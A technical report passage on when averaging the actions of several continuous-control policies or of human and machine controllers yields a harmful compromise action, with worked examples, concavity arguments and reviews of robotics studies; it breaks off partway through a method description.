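# Compromise actions when averaging continuous-control policies that prefer different good actions

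## Policies, ensembles and the averaged action

Action averaging is a way of running several learned controllers as one. Each controller proposes an action, and the machine carries out the arithmetic mean. Researchers have used it on simulated walking robots, a simulated gas turbine and robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. It tends to work when the controllers roughly agree. When they prefer different good actions, the mean can be an action that none of them would take. For example, if one controller swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, the machine averages the two and drives into it.

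A *compromise action* is an executed action that lies between the controllers' proposals but that none of them proposed. Many compromise actions are harmless, and some are improvements. A compromise action counts as harmful when it is worse than every proposal.

### Policies, values and critics

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action in a given situation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error using a numerical reward, while imitation learning fits it to recorded expert demonstrations. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, distinguishes deterministic policies, which map a situation to a single action, from stochastic ones, which sample from a probability distribution over actions. Stochastic policies are useful for exploration and, according to Stanford University's *RL Basics*, for modelling demonstrations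 in which more than one action is reasonable.

In Go or an Atari game, the player chooses from a finite list of moves. A robot's action is a list of real numbers, such as a steering angle or a torque for each joint, and is called a *continuous action*. If each number can take any value in an interval, the midpoint of any two actions is also an action the robot can carry out.

The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. The learner has to estimate this function, usually with a second network called the *critic*. The critic can be wrong, and an actor trained to maximise the critic's output inherits its errors.

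An *ensemble* is a set of policies that run together. Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it needs two ingredients, the policies and a method of aggregation. That method, the *aggregation rule*, turns the proposals of the members (the *actors*) into one executed action. The plainest rule for N actors π₁ to π_N is the unweighted mean:

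a = (1/N) · (π₁(s) + π₂(s) + … + π_N(s))

### A car, an obstacle and five actors

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. The action is a single number, the steering u, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The car clears the obstacle only if |u| is at least 0.3. The action value is then

- Q(u) = 1 − | |u| − 0.5 | if |u| ≥ 0.3, and
- Q(u) = −10 if |u| < 0.3.

This function has two equal peaks, at −0.5 and +0.5, with a pit 0.6 wide between them. Each peak is a *mode*, a separate cluster of good actions. The value changes gradually outside the pit, so a car that barely clears the obstacle, at |u| = 0.3, still gets 0.8.

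| Actor | Proposed steering u | Value if executed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.95 |
| 4 | +0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | +0.55 | 0.95 |
| Mean of the five | −0.10 | −10 |

Any of the five actors alone would have steered the car past the obstacle with a value of at least 0.90, but the ensemble hits it. No actor's steering is seriously wrong, so training each one better individually would not obviously help. Even if all five steered at exactly −0.5 or +0.5, the mean of three lefts and two rights would still be −0.10.

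### Why designers average

People usually build an ensemble because they don't trust any single member. Duell and Udluft wanted controllers for gas turbines, where trying out a bad policy costs money and can damage the hardware. They ran 25 training trials of 2,500 rounds each and found that policy quality never stabilized, so longer training did not remove the risk of picking a poor policy. Combining 25 policies reduced that risk considerably.

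Taking the mean requires the least computation of any rule for combining an ensemble's proposed actions. It needs no critic or further training, only a sum and a division for each number in the action, so most of the computation goes into running the members. It also gives smooth behaviour, because a small shift in one proposal moves the mean only slightly, whereas a rule that picks one proposal can jump from one to another.

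The statistical argument is that averaging cancels errors. Let L members estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ². If the errors are independent, the mean has variance σ²/L. Lecture notes from UC Merced add the correction for the general case: positive correlation between the members makes the variance larger. If every pair of members has correlation ρ, it comes to

σ²/L + ρσ² · (L − 1)/L.

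If five actors each output −0.5 plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are independent, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.077, and most of the benefit is lost. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the members share, because the average has the same expectation as each member, as the University of Toronto's *Ensembles I* notes.

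For this reason, designers try to make the members err differently. *Cascade* (Schmöcker and Dockhorn, 2025), a paper on ensembles for continuous control, describes cancelling the bias that each actor picks up from its own critic as one common motive for averaging. Averaging can do this only to the extent that the biases differ between critics. The calculation also assumes that there is one right answer and that every member estimates it.

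### Three places where an average arises

The members of an ensemble need not be separate networks. Action averaging can arise in a control system in three ways, and the cause of disagreement differs slightly in each.

**Separately trained actors.** In *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) trained five actors for simulated walking robots. All five learned from the same data, but each had its own critic, and the critics started from different random weights so that their biases would differ. To keep performance stable, the system executed the mean of the five outputs during evaluation. The researchers chose five actors to balance performance and computing cost. *Swarm Behavior Cloning* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach in imitation learning, with networks trained separately on the same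 demonstrations. Separate actors can differ consistently, so one that has learned to pass on the left may do so every time.

**Repeated samples from one stochastic policy.** Many recent robot policies are generative models, which turn random noise into an action. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, studied generative policies that transform a random vector z, in nine small steps, into an action suited to the observation. A new z gives a new action for the same observation. To test for strongly separated modes, they drew 64 such vectors and executed the mean of the resulting actions. They reasoned that if the policy had learned such modes, the mean would fall between them and performance would collapse. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, repeated the test on larger pretrained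 robot models.

**Predictions made at successive moments.** Many robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. If the policy predicts a new chunk before the old one has run out, the chunks overlap, and several predictions exist for the same moment. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced averaging these predictions, which it calls *temporal ensembling*. Without it, the robot took in a new observation abruptly at the start of each chunk and could jerk. Averaging removed the jerks without extra training, though the network had to run more often. Temporal ensembling blends only predictions for the same moment, whereas ordinary smoothing blends actions meant for neighbouring moments and so distorts them.

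Jiang (2026) calculates in *Median Temporal Ensembling* that seven or eight predictions contribute to the action at almost every step in a system that predicts 16 steps at a time, uses the last two observations and queries the policy every second step. The action at step 100 draws on the eight queries made at steps 86, 88 and so on up to 100. The i-th prediction has weight exp(−m·i). Zhao and colleagues number from the oldest prediction, which therefore weighs most, whereas Jiang numbers from the newest. The difference hardly matters at the setting Jiang tested, m = 0.01, because the smallest of eight weights is still 93% of the largest, which makes the rule close to a plain mean.

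Here the ensemble's members are predictions that one policy made at different times, and an older prediction may differ from a newer one simply because the robot has since seen something new. But if the policy is stochastic, each chunk is also sampled separately. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, point out that demonstrations often carry a hidden strategy that persists over many steps, such as the demonstrator's handedness. One chunk may then follow a left-hander's strategy and the next a right-hander's, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the average of the two may not match any plausible strategy.

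### Noise and modes

Two members can disagree because they make different errors around the same action, or because they prefer different good actions. The variance calculation covers only the first case, disagreement from noise. The second case is disagreement between modes, and such a set of proposals is *multimodal*.

The running example contains both cases. Actors 1, 2 and 3 all pass on the left, with actions near −0.5. Their mean action, −0.517, has a value of 0.983, which is higher than the values of two of the three actors and higher than their average value of 0.95. Actors 4 and 5 have a mean action of +0.525, with a value of 0.975, exactly their average value. Within each cluster, the mean action is at least as good as the actors' average, as expected from the statistics. The crash comes entirely from averaging across the two clusters.

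The distance between proposals does not show whether they form separate modes. Nüßlein and colleagues define the *mean action difference* as the average distance over all pairs of members. For the five actors it is 0.66, against 0.10 among the three on the left. Yet five proposals spaced evenly from −0.66 to +0.66 also have a mean action difference of 0.66. On an empty road, where straight ahead is best, that spread would only reflect inaccuracy, and the mean of 0 would be the best action. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) treats the variance of joint positions across five samples as a sign that a robot policy is multimodal, but a single broad cluster could produce the same variance.

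Human demonstrations contain both kinds of variation. Zhou and colleagues list differences in strategy, differences in speed and execution errors among the sources, and note that one line of research models the variation as multimodality while another filters it out as noise. Some variation is neither a different strategy nor a mistake. For example, the one person who recorded the demonstrations for Zhao and colleagues passed a piece of tape from one gripper to the other at a slightly different point in the air each time. A point halfway between two good handover points is probably good too, so this variation behaves like noise when actions are averaged.

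True modes may also occur only at a few moments. *MARS Policy* (2026) ties them to ambiguous decision points, and *VFP* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can take several paths around obstacles to reach its goal. Likewise, once the car is well over to the left, passing on the right is no longer a good action, and any remaining disagreement among competent actors is noise.

Averaging can also do harm when the training data contain no rival strategies. Nüßlein and colleagues trained six networks on one expert policy's single demonstration of a simulated lunar landing. At one moment they plotted, the averaged action had a lower estimated value than all six proposals. A single demonstration is very unlikely to have taught the networks two competing plans. More likely, the proposals differed because the networks had little data for that state, and their average fell in a region of lower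 action value. Nüßlein and colleagues find that disagreement grows where data are scarce.

### Labels have no midpoint

The difficulty disappears if the actors choose among the labels "left", "right" and "straight". If three choose left and two choose right, a majority vote gives left. "Straight" cannot win because nobody chose it. Schmidt-Thieme's *Machine Learning 2* gives the textbook practice, which is to average continuous outputs and vote on nominal ones (labels). Labels prevent a compromise because they have no midpoint, but that protection is lost if a programmer codes left as −1, straight as 0 and right as +1 and then averages the codes. The result is −0.2, which rounds to straight. Voting does not carry over directly to real numbers, because an ensemble will usually propose any given continuous action only once, as Duell and Udluft note.

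The report next covers the exact condition under which averaging causes harm, measurements of how often this happens, the remedies (drawing one member's action, fitting a single peak, voting and scoring candidates), and the matching results in social choice theory.

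## When the midpoint is worse than every proposal

The average of several good actions can be worse than all of them when the action value forms two hills, because the average can land in the valley between them. If the value forms a single hill, the average is always at least as good as the worst proposal.

### What concavity guarantees

A function is *concave* if a straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph. For the action value, this means that for any actions a and b and any weight w between 0 and 1,

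Q(w·a + (1 − w)·b) ≥ w·Q(a) + (1 − w)·Q(b).

Suppose this holds over a region that contains all the proposals and every point between them. Then the averaged action is worth at least as much as the members are worth on average:

Q(w₁a₁ + … + w_N a_N) ≥ w₁Q(a₁) + … + w_N Q(a_N),

for any weights that are not negative and add up to 1. This is Jensen's inequality. With two members it is simply the definition of concavity. With three, first average a₁ and a₂ into one action b, using the weights w₁/(w₁ + w₂) and w₂/(w₁ + w₂). The full average is then an average of b and a₃, so by the definition its value is at least (w₁ + w₂)·Q(b) + w₃·Q(a₃). The definition also puts Q(b) at or above the weighted average of Q(a₁) and Q(a₂), and substituting that gives the inequality for three members. Each further member takes one more step of the same kind.

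To the left of the obstacle, the car's value rises linearly to a peak at −0.5 and then falls linearly, so it is concave. The average of the actions proposed by actors 1, 2 and 3 therefore has a value at least as high as the average of their separate values. For actors 4 and 5, the two are equal because the value falls linearly from one action to the other.

A weaker condition is enough to rule out a harmful compromise. For every level c, the actions worth at least c must form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If the worst proposal is worth c, all the proposals lie in that set, and so does their average. The condition is also necessary, because if one of these sets is not convex, some weighted average of two actions in it lies outside it and is worth less than both. Functions that meet the condition are *quasi-concave*. For a single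 number such as steering, this means that the value never rises again once it has started to fall.

Even with quasi-concavity, the average action can do worse than a proposal picked at random. Suppose a robot must push a peg into a slot, and the push succeeds only within 0.1 of the centre. Three actors aim at the exact centre and a fourth aims 0.5 to one side. Their mean is 0.125 off centre, so it misses. This is no worse than the fourth actor's miss, but picking an actor at random would succeed three times out of four.

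### Two peaks and a valley

The car's value is neither concave nor quasi-concave over the whole steering range, because the actions worth at least 0.9 form two separate intervals, one on each side of the obstacle. The five actors' actions are worth 0.96 on average. If the value were concave, Jensen's inequality would guarantee that the averaged action is worth at least that much, but it is worth −10.

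Averaging across a valley can do harm, but it doesn't always. If the obstacle were a puddle, so that steering between −0.3 and +0.3 was worth 0.8, the five actors' average would still be worse than every proposal. But two poor actors that steer at −0.9 and +0.9, each worth 0.6, would gain by averaging, because steering at 0 takes the car through the puddle and is worth 0.8.

Adding members to an ensemble can make it worse. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves that adding members never raises the expected loss when the loss is convex (equivalently, when the value is concave). If the loss is smooth but not convex, the effect depends on its shape around the point the average approaches as the ensemble grows. Once the ensemble is large enough, adding members lowers the expected loss if the loss is convex around that point and raises it if the loss is concave there.

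That theorem doesn't apply to the car example, where value changes too abruptly, but the pattern is similar. Suppose each actor independently learns to steer at −0.5 with probability 0.6 and at +0.5 with probability 0.4. A single actor never crashes. Averaging five actors causes a crash in 58% of ensembles, and averaging 25 causes a crash in 97%, because a larger ensemble's mean lies closer to −0.10.

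### Why disagreement looks like an asset

A classic result on ensembles appears to recommend disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied networks that each estimate the same number y. If the members output a₁ to a_N and their weighted mean is ā, then

(ā − y)² = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā)².

The squared error of the mean equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread, a result called the *ambiguity decomposition*. It follows from writing each member's error as (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − y), squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term disappears because the deviations from ā average to zero.

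Because the spread is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that disagreement among the networks is desirable.

For the five actors, the calculation comes out as follows, with either good action as the target:

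| | Target −0.5 | Target +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.623 |
| Spread | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.160 | 0.360 |

Averaging cuts the squared error relative to a target of −0.5 by 62%, but the car still crashes. This error measures the distance to only one of the two good actions, so actor 4 gets an error of 1.00 for steering at +0.5, which is a perfect action. If the error is instead the squared distance to the nearer good action, the members' mean error is only 0.003, while the averaged action's error is still 0.16, about 53 times as large.

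Spread helps under squared error because squared error is convex. Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, derive an approximate version for any loss that is smooth enough to differentiate twice, and there the benefit of diversity depends on the loss function. A short calculation shows why. If the value is smooth and the proposals lie close together, then

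Q(ā) ≈ (members' average value) − ½ · Q″(ā) · (spread),

where Q″ is the curvature. On a hilltop the curvature is negative, so spread raises the value of the average. In a valley it is positive, and spread lowers it.

Krogh and Vedelsby valued the spread partly because a designer can calculate it without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, the spread does not show whether the midpoint is better or worse than the proposals.

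### Blending two paths

The same failure appears when a car's controller averages whole paths, such as two that share a start and an end but pass an obstacle on opposite sides. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) calls two paths *homotopic* if a continuous deformation turns one into the other, with both ends fixed, without touching any obstacle. On flat ground, these two paths are not homotopic, because a string laid along the left-hand path with its ends fixed cannot slide over to the right-hand path without crossing the obstacle.

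Now blend the left path L and the right path R moment by moment:

P_w(t) = (1 − w)·L(t) + w·R(t).

The blended path is the left path L at w = 0 and the right path R at w = 1. As w grows, the path changes continuously and its ends stay in place, so the blend deforms L into R. Because L and R are not homotopic in the space around the obstacle, the blended path must collide with the obstacle for at least one weight strictly between 0 and 1. The argument uses only continuity, so more elaborate continuous blends fail too, as the later section on continuous rules explains.

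An unequal blend can collide even when an equal one is safe. Suppose the obstacle reaches 0.5 metres to either side of the centre line, and both paths pass it at the same moment, the left one at −3 metres and the right one at +1 metre. If the right-hand path has weight w, the blend passes at −3 + 4w metres. An equal blend passes at −1 metre and is safe, but any w between 0.625 and 0.875 leads to a collision.

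The average of two paths can hit an obstacle even when the paths are homotopic. A drone's path to the left of a box can deform into a path to the right by rising over the top, but if both paths are at the same height, their average goes through the box. *Homotopic Path Set Planning for Robot Manipulation and Navigation* (2024) therefore imposes a stricter test that is also easier to check. Every weighted average of any two paths in a set must stay in free space.

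### Unequal weights

Changing the weights can prevent the crash. The left-hand actors' mean steering is −0.517 and the right-hand actors' is +0.525. If the left-hand actors split a total weight of p equally and the right-hand actors split the remaining 1 − p equally, the executed steering is 0.525 − 1.042·p. The car crashes for any p between about 0.22 and 0.79. Weighting all the actors equally gives p = 0.6, well inside that range.

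At p = 0.8 the car steers at −0.308 and just clears the obstacle. That action is worth 0.81, still less than the worst actor's 0.90. The left-hand group needs about 89% of the weight for the average to match even the worst actor, which leaves the other two with little influence.

Changing the weights can also make a safe blend unsafe. In the example with two paths, the right-hand path is safe, and so is the blend that gives it a weight of 0.5. But if a designer comes to trust that path more and raises its weight to 0.75, the blend steers the car into the middle of the obstacle.

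### Rotations

Some averages fail because of how a robot represents its actions. Headings of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, and the heading midway between them is 0°. But the mean of the two numbers is 180°, the opposite direction, because the numbers jump from 360 back to 0 even though the direction changes smoothly.

Averaging can fail in a similar way for orientations in three dimensions. Robotics software often represents a rotation as a *quaternion*, a list of four numbers, and the quaternions q and −q represent the same rotation. Two members can therefore choose the same rotation but output q and −q, whose mean is zero and doesn't represent any rotation.

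Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* when they blend a person's target for a robot arm with a machine's. They take an ordinary average of the positions. For orientations, they make sure the two quaternions lie in the same hemisphere, then move along the arc between them (spherical linear interpolation). This method has no unique answer when the orientations are exactly half a turn apart, because two arcs are then equally short.

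The choice of averaging method matters little for small rotations. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages rotations directly, as vectors that point along the rotation axis and have the angle as their length. Its commands are small steps, limited in one simulator to 0.5 radians of rotation each. For two rotations of that size about perpendicular axes, the direct mean differs from the spherical midpoint by about 0.2°.

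A better averaging formula removes errors of this kind, but the midpoint between two good actions can still be worse than both. For example, a gripper might reach a mug's handle from the left or the right, and the correctly computed orientation halfway between may miss the handle.

### Actions whose parts belong together

An action usually consists of several numbers, and a good value for one may depend on the others. Suppose a car can leave a junction by a wide bend with a radius of 100 metres at 20 metres per second, or by a tight bend with a radius of 6.25 metres at 5 metres per second. The action consists of the speed v and the curvature κ (one divided by the radius), and the tyres must supply a sideways acceleration of v²·κ.

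| | Speed (m/s) | Curvature (1/m) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide bend | 20 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| Tight bend | 5 | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| Average | 12.5 | 0.085 | 13.3 |

Either plan is comfortable, but their average needs more grip than ordinary road tyres have. Its speed of 12.5 metres per second and curvature of 0.085 per metre are dangerous only in combination, which requires a lateral acceleration of about 13 m/s². Choosing speed and curvature separately from among the proposals can be even worse, because the speed of the wide bend with the curvature of the tight one would need 64 m/s².

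Averaging preserves linear constraints between the parts of a plan. If each plan sends two grippers to a shared meeting point, the averaged plan also sends both to one point. Averaging can break constraints that involve a product, a curve or an either-or choice. Opening or closing a gripper is an either-or choice, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues leave it out of their average. The person can switch the gripper, and the policy cannot switch it back for a while afterwards.

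### When the midpoint is best

If the obstacle is removed and the value is 1 − u², driving straight ahead is best. The same five actors are now all inaccurate, with values from 0.64 to 0.80 and an average of 0.727. Their averaged action of −0.10 has a value of 0.99, higher than any of theirs. The gain over their average value is 0.263, which equals the spread term in the ambiguity decomposition because the value is now 1 minus the squared distance to a single target.

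The five proposals are the same as before, so a rule based only on them cannot distinguish the empty road from the blocked one and must either risk the crash or give up the gain. Distinguishing the two requires information about the value of actions between the proposals, or at least about why the members disagree.

The gain is also largest when the members are poorly trained. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020) argue in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* that if the errors in the members' value estimates are random noise, averaging those estimates helps less as training converges on a single policy.

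### Shared control

In *shared control*, a person and a machine steer the same vehicle or robot at the same time. They form an ensemble of two, and the usual aggregation rule is a weighted mean, known in the field as *linear blending*:

u = K_h·u_h + K_R·u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1,

where u_h is the person's command and u_R the machine's. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes this as the de facto standard, widely used on powered wheelchairs, and argues that it can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one.

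Trautman begins with the case in which blending is correct. Suppose the machine's beliefs about good commands form one bell curve around u_R with variance σ², and a second bell curve with variance γ expresses how closely the executed command should follow the person's. The product of the two curves peaks at

(σ²·u_h + γ·u_R) / (σ² + γ),

which is a linear blend. But the derivation needs the machine to have a single good plan. With two safe routes through a field of obstacles, the machine submits only its favourite, even if its second choice is nearly as good and lies close to the person's.

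The designer then has no good choice of weights. If K_h and K_R are similar, the blend may hit an obstacle. A much larger K_R overrides a safe human decision, and a much larger K_h leaves the person without help.

Trautman's alternative, *probabilistic shared control*, keeps all the machine's plans but reduces the probability of each according to its distance from the person's command. Suppose the machine assigns −0.5 a probability of 0.6 and +0.5 a probability of 0.4, and the person steers at +0.5. If the combined variance is 0.1, the left-hand plan's score falls by a factor of e⁵, to about 0.004, while the right-hand plan's stays at 0.4. The car therefore goes right, whereas an equal blend of the person's command and the machine's most probable plan would have sent it straight ahead.

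Trautman also states a theorem that linear blending is suboptimal whenever the model of the person or of the machine has more than one mode. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the optimum and the blend generally differ. Trautman accepts that blending is still optimal if the person's most likely plan is close to the machine's. The paper contains no experiments.

**Wheelchairs.** In 2017, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, tested both methods on a simulated wheelchair. Able-bodied participants drove through a corridor with tight spots and a narrow doorway, with a joystick, a head-array (switches worked by moving the head) or a sip-puff switch (worked by breath). Thirteen people took part, and the analysis covers the ten who finished every condition. The mean number of collisions per run, with standard deviations, was:

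| Interface | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.00 ± 22.50 | 9.4 ± 14.06 | 5.36 ± 3.47 |
| Head-array | 8.55 ± 8.09 | 1.33 ± 0.71 | 2.20 ± 1.32 |

Both methods significantly reduced collisions with the sip-puff switch and the head-array, but neither significantly improved driving with the joystick. Participants had fewer collisions under probabilistic control when using the sip-puff switch, the hardest interface to use. With the head-array, they had fewer under linear blending and generally preferred it. Ezeh and colleagues judged the two methods similar overall.

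This only weakly supports Trautman's warning. The study also used a favourable version of blending, because the planner's weight rose towards 1 as the wheelchair approached an obstacle, where an equal blend would be most dangerous. The collision counts do not show how many collisions happened because the person and the planner chose different sides.

In a car with a motorised steering wheel, the averaging can be mechanical. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) models the driver's arms and the motor as two springs that pull the wheel towards different angles. The wheel settles near the average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness. In the paper's simulation, the driver and the automation steered in opposite directions, and with fixed motor stiffness their commands cancelled and the wheel angle stayed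 near zero. The proposed remedy reduces the motor's stiffness when the two disagree, which gives the driver's angle more weight.

Giving way to the driver is right only if the driver has chosen well. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) therefore also lets the motor stiffen when the driver's command is too weak to avoid an obstacle. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) simulates the opposite case, in which only the driver has noticed the obstacle. The more weight the automation had, the worse the car avoided the obstacle and the harder the driver had to work.

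**Robot arms.** Zhou, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of combining a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy. Whenever the person moved the controls, the system used an equal blend, gave the person full control (takeover), or set the policy's weight by how closely the two directions agreed. Fourteen people did two simulated tasks, and thirteen of them did two more on a real arm. The success rates were:

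| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

In simulation, the equal blend did no better than the person alone. One simulated task required the person to keep pushing directly against the policy's motion, and equal and opposite commands cancel when averaged. On the real arm, the equal blend clearly beat both the person alone and the policy alone. Part of that gain did not come from averaging, because the policy worked alone more than half the time.

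Weighting the policy by how well it agrees with the person can still steer the arm into an obstacle. The policy's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−6·cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the policy's command and the person's. The weight is almost 1 when the commands agree and almost 0 when they are opposed, but exactly one half when they are at right angles. If the policy steers 45° to the left of an obstacle and the person steers 45° to the right at the same speed, the commands get equal weight and the arm moves straight towards the obstacle. Zhou, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both of their blending methods can cause a collision in this way.

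A simple safeguard is to ignore any human command that the machine classifies as unsafe. Trautman (2017), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, gives the example of a driver who looks up, panics and jerks the wheel while the car is driving safely. The safeguard prevents the crash. But when the same car has to merge into heavy traffic, the driver may spot a gap that the machine rates as too risky, and the safeguard then blocks the merge. Both examples are thought experiments, and a better model of traffic would weaken the second.

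Guler and colleagues instead apply the safeguard after the blend. Their controller takes the averaged command and searches for the joint movement that follows it most closely while keeping a safety margin from obstacles. In simulations and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants, this reduced the time spent inside the safety margin without hurting task performance. In the running example, such a filter would move the car's steering from −0.10 to the nearest safe value, −0.30. The car would clear the obstacle, but the action's value would be 0.80, lower than the 0.90 that the worst of the five actors would have achieved.

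## How often averaging does harm in practice

On standard benchmarks, averaging usually raises or lowers a policy's success rate by no more than a few percentage points, though one recent study of robot policies found a clear loss. Most benchmarks contain few situations in which two good actions have a bad one between them, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that averaging is safe in those situations.

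### Separately trained policies

In 2013, Duell and Udluft tested ensembles of 25 policies on two simulated tasks, controlling a gas turbine and swinging a pole upright. Each turbine action adjusts two controls, and the reward depends on combustion noise, emissions and thermal stress. In the pole task, the controller applies a force of up to 15 newtons in either direction.

Each ensemble combined one policy from each of 25 training runs, all from the same round of training, and there was one ensemble for each of 500 successive rounds. All 500 performed reliably on the turbine. On the pole task, some ensembles swung the pole up late or unsteadily, but none failed, and considerably more ensembles than single policies brought it to a stable upright position.

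Duell and Udluft tried the mean, the median of each number in the action, and three rules that find the most crowded part of the action space or discard outliers (see the section on voting). They report that all five performed about equally well. This is weak evidence in favour of the mean, because they plot results for only one of the crowding rules and give no separate figures for the others, and their 500 ensembles all draw on the same 25 training runs.

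The pole task does contain a mild fork. When the pole hangs at rest, pushing left is as good as pushing right, and the average of the two leaves it hanging. But 25 different pushes will rarely cancel exactly. Once the pole moves, its direction of swing determines which push adds energy, so competent policies should agree. A poor average therefore causes only a short delay, whereas the car in the running example cannot recover from one.

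Stronger evidence that averaging can help comes from ED2, the five-actor method of Januszewski and colleagues. They compared it with the single-agent method on which they had built it, with 30 training runs each. The median returns on four simulated walking robots were:

| Robot | Single agent | ED2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Walker | 5,458 | 6,222 |
| Ant | 5,507 | 6,862 |
| Humanoid | 6,456 | 7,307 |

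ED2 also explores differently during training, so the table alone does not show that averaging caused the gain. To separate the two effects, Januszewski and colleagues trained the full ensemble as usual but let only its first actor control the robot in tests. Performance fell to about the level of the single agent and was even less stable, so the benefit depended on averaging.

How well averaging worked also depended on how the actors were trained. In normal training, the five actors took turns controlling the robot, each for a whole episode, and all of them learned from the pooled data. When only one actor collected the data, the performance of the five-actor average collapsed. Januszewski and colleagues suggest that this happened because the other actors had learned from situations unlike those they later met.

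They also tested a rule that executes the proposed action the critics rate highest on average. It did worse than the mean on the standard walking tasks, but better on two custom tasks in which the humanoid had to find a target region. One of these tasks has two target regions, so averaging could send the robot between them. The other has only one, so a choice between targets cannot fully explain the improvement.

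In *SEERL* (2020), Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues objected that Duell and Udluft had used environments that were too simple and had not published a comparison of their rules. They adopted four of the rules, including the mean, for more complex simulated robots. They warned that even one extremely biased member can make averaging fail. In the running example, if four actors steer at −0.5 and a fifth steers at +1, the mean is −0.2 and the car crashes. Steering at +1 is poor but safe, with a value of 0.5.

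Saphal and colleagues also found that too much disagreement hurts. Their method saves several policies from one training run, raising the learning rate sharply after each save so that the next policy differs. These ensembles beat ensembles of independently trained policies on the video game Breakout and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On Breakout, the independent policies' action distributions overlapped little, and Saphal and colleagues suggest that this is why voting could not find a good action. Breakout has a finite list of moves, so this result concerns disagreement in general, not the danger of averaging two good actions into a bad one.

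### Samples from one robot policy

Recent studies mostly average repeated samples from a single generative policy. Pan and colleagues did this with 64 samples on three simulated tasks. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In Kitchen, a robot arm completes several household subtasks, which the demonstrations complete in different orders. Tool-Hang requires a precise insertion. On all three tasks, the mean did two to four percentage points worse than a single random sample. Strongly separated modes would have caused a much larger drop.

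Pan and colleagues also looked directly for modes in the states where they most expected to find them. For Push-T they chose a state on the block's axis of symmetry, where the left and right routes are equivalent. For Kitchen they chose a starting state with several possible first subtasks. For Tool-Hang they chose the moment just before insertion, where human demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time. In each case the samples formed a single cluster, and in the Push-T state they all went to the same side.

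Zhou and colleagues extended the test to three large pretrained models: NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Cosmos3-Nano, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They left each trained policy unchanged and compared one sampled action chunk with the mean of 16. They averaged every number in the action, including the gripper commands.

GR00T N1.7 attempted 24 humanoid tasks from the RoboCasa-GR1 benchmark, about 20 times each. Its success rate was 40.63% with one sample and 43.23% with the mean. Averaging raised successes from 8 in 20 to 14 in 20 on one task and lowered them from 9 in 20 to 4 in 21 on another. With so few attempts per task, chance alone would often produce differences of this size somewhere among 24 tasks. If the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall change in success rate runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8.

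The π0.5 result is much more precise. That model attempted each of the 40 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark 100 times, and succeeded 3,890 times with one sample and 3,893 times with the mean. Averaging is therefore unlikely to lower its success rate by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Cosmos3-Nano attempted each of the ten tasks in the LIBERO-10 subset ten times, and succeeded 96 times with one sample and 98 times with the mean. Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once, and conclude that averaging need not harm these policies, but do not claim that it improves them.

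### A case in which averaging did worse

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found that averaging reduced performance with *world action models*, which are robot policies that predict future camera observations as well as actions. They mainly studied whether these predictions match what the cameras record after the robot acts, and whether a close match is associated with success. They then used agreement among the predictions to choose between candidate actions without a critic, and tested averaging the actions as an alternative.

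Their selection rule works as follows:

1. Sample eight candidates, each with an action chunk and a predicted future observation.
2. Average the eight predicted futures, in the compressed form that the model uses internally.
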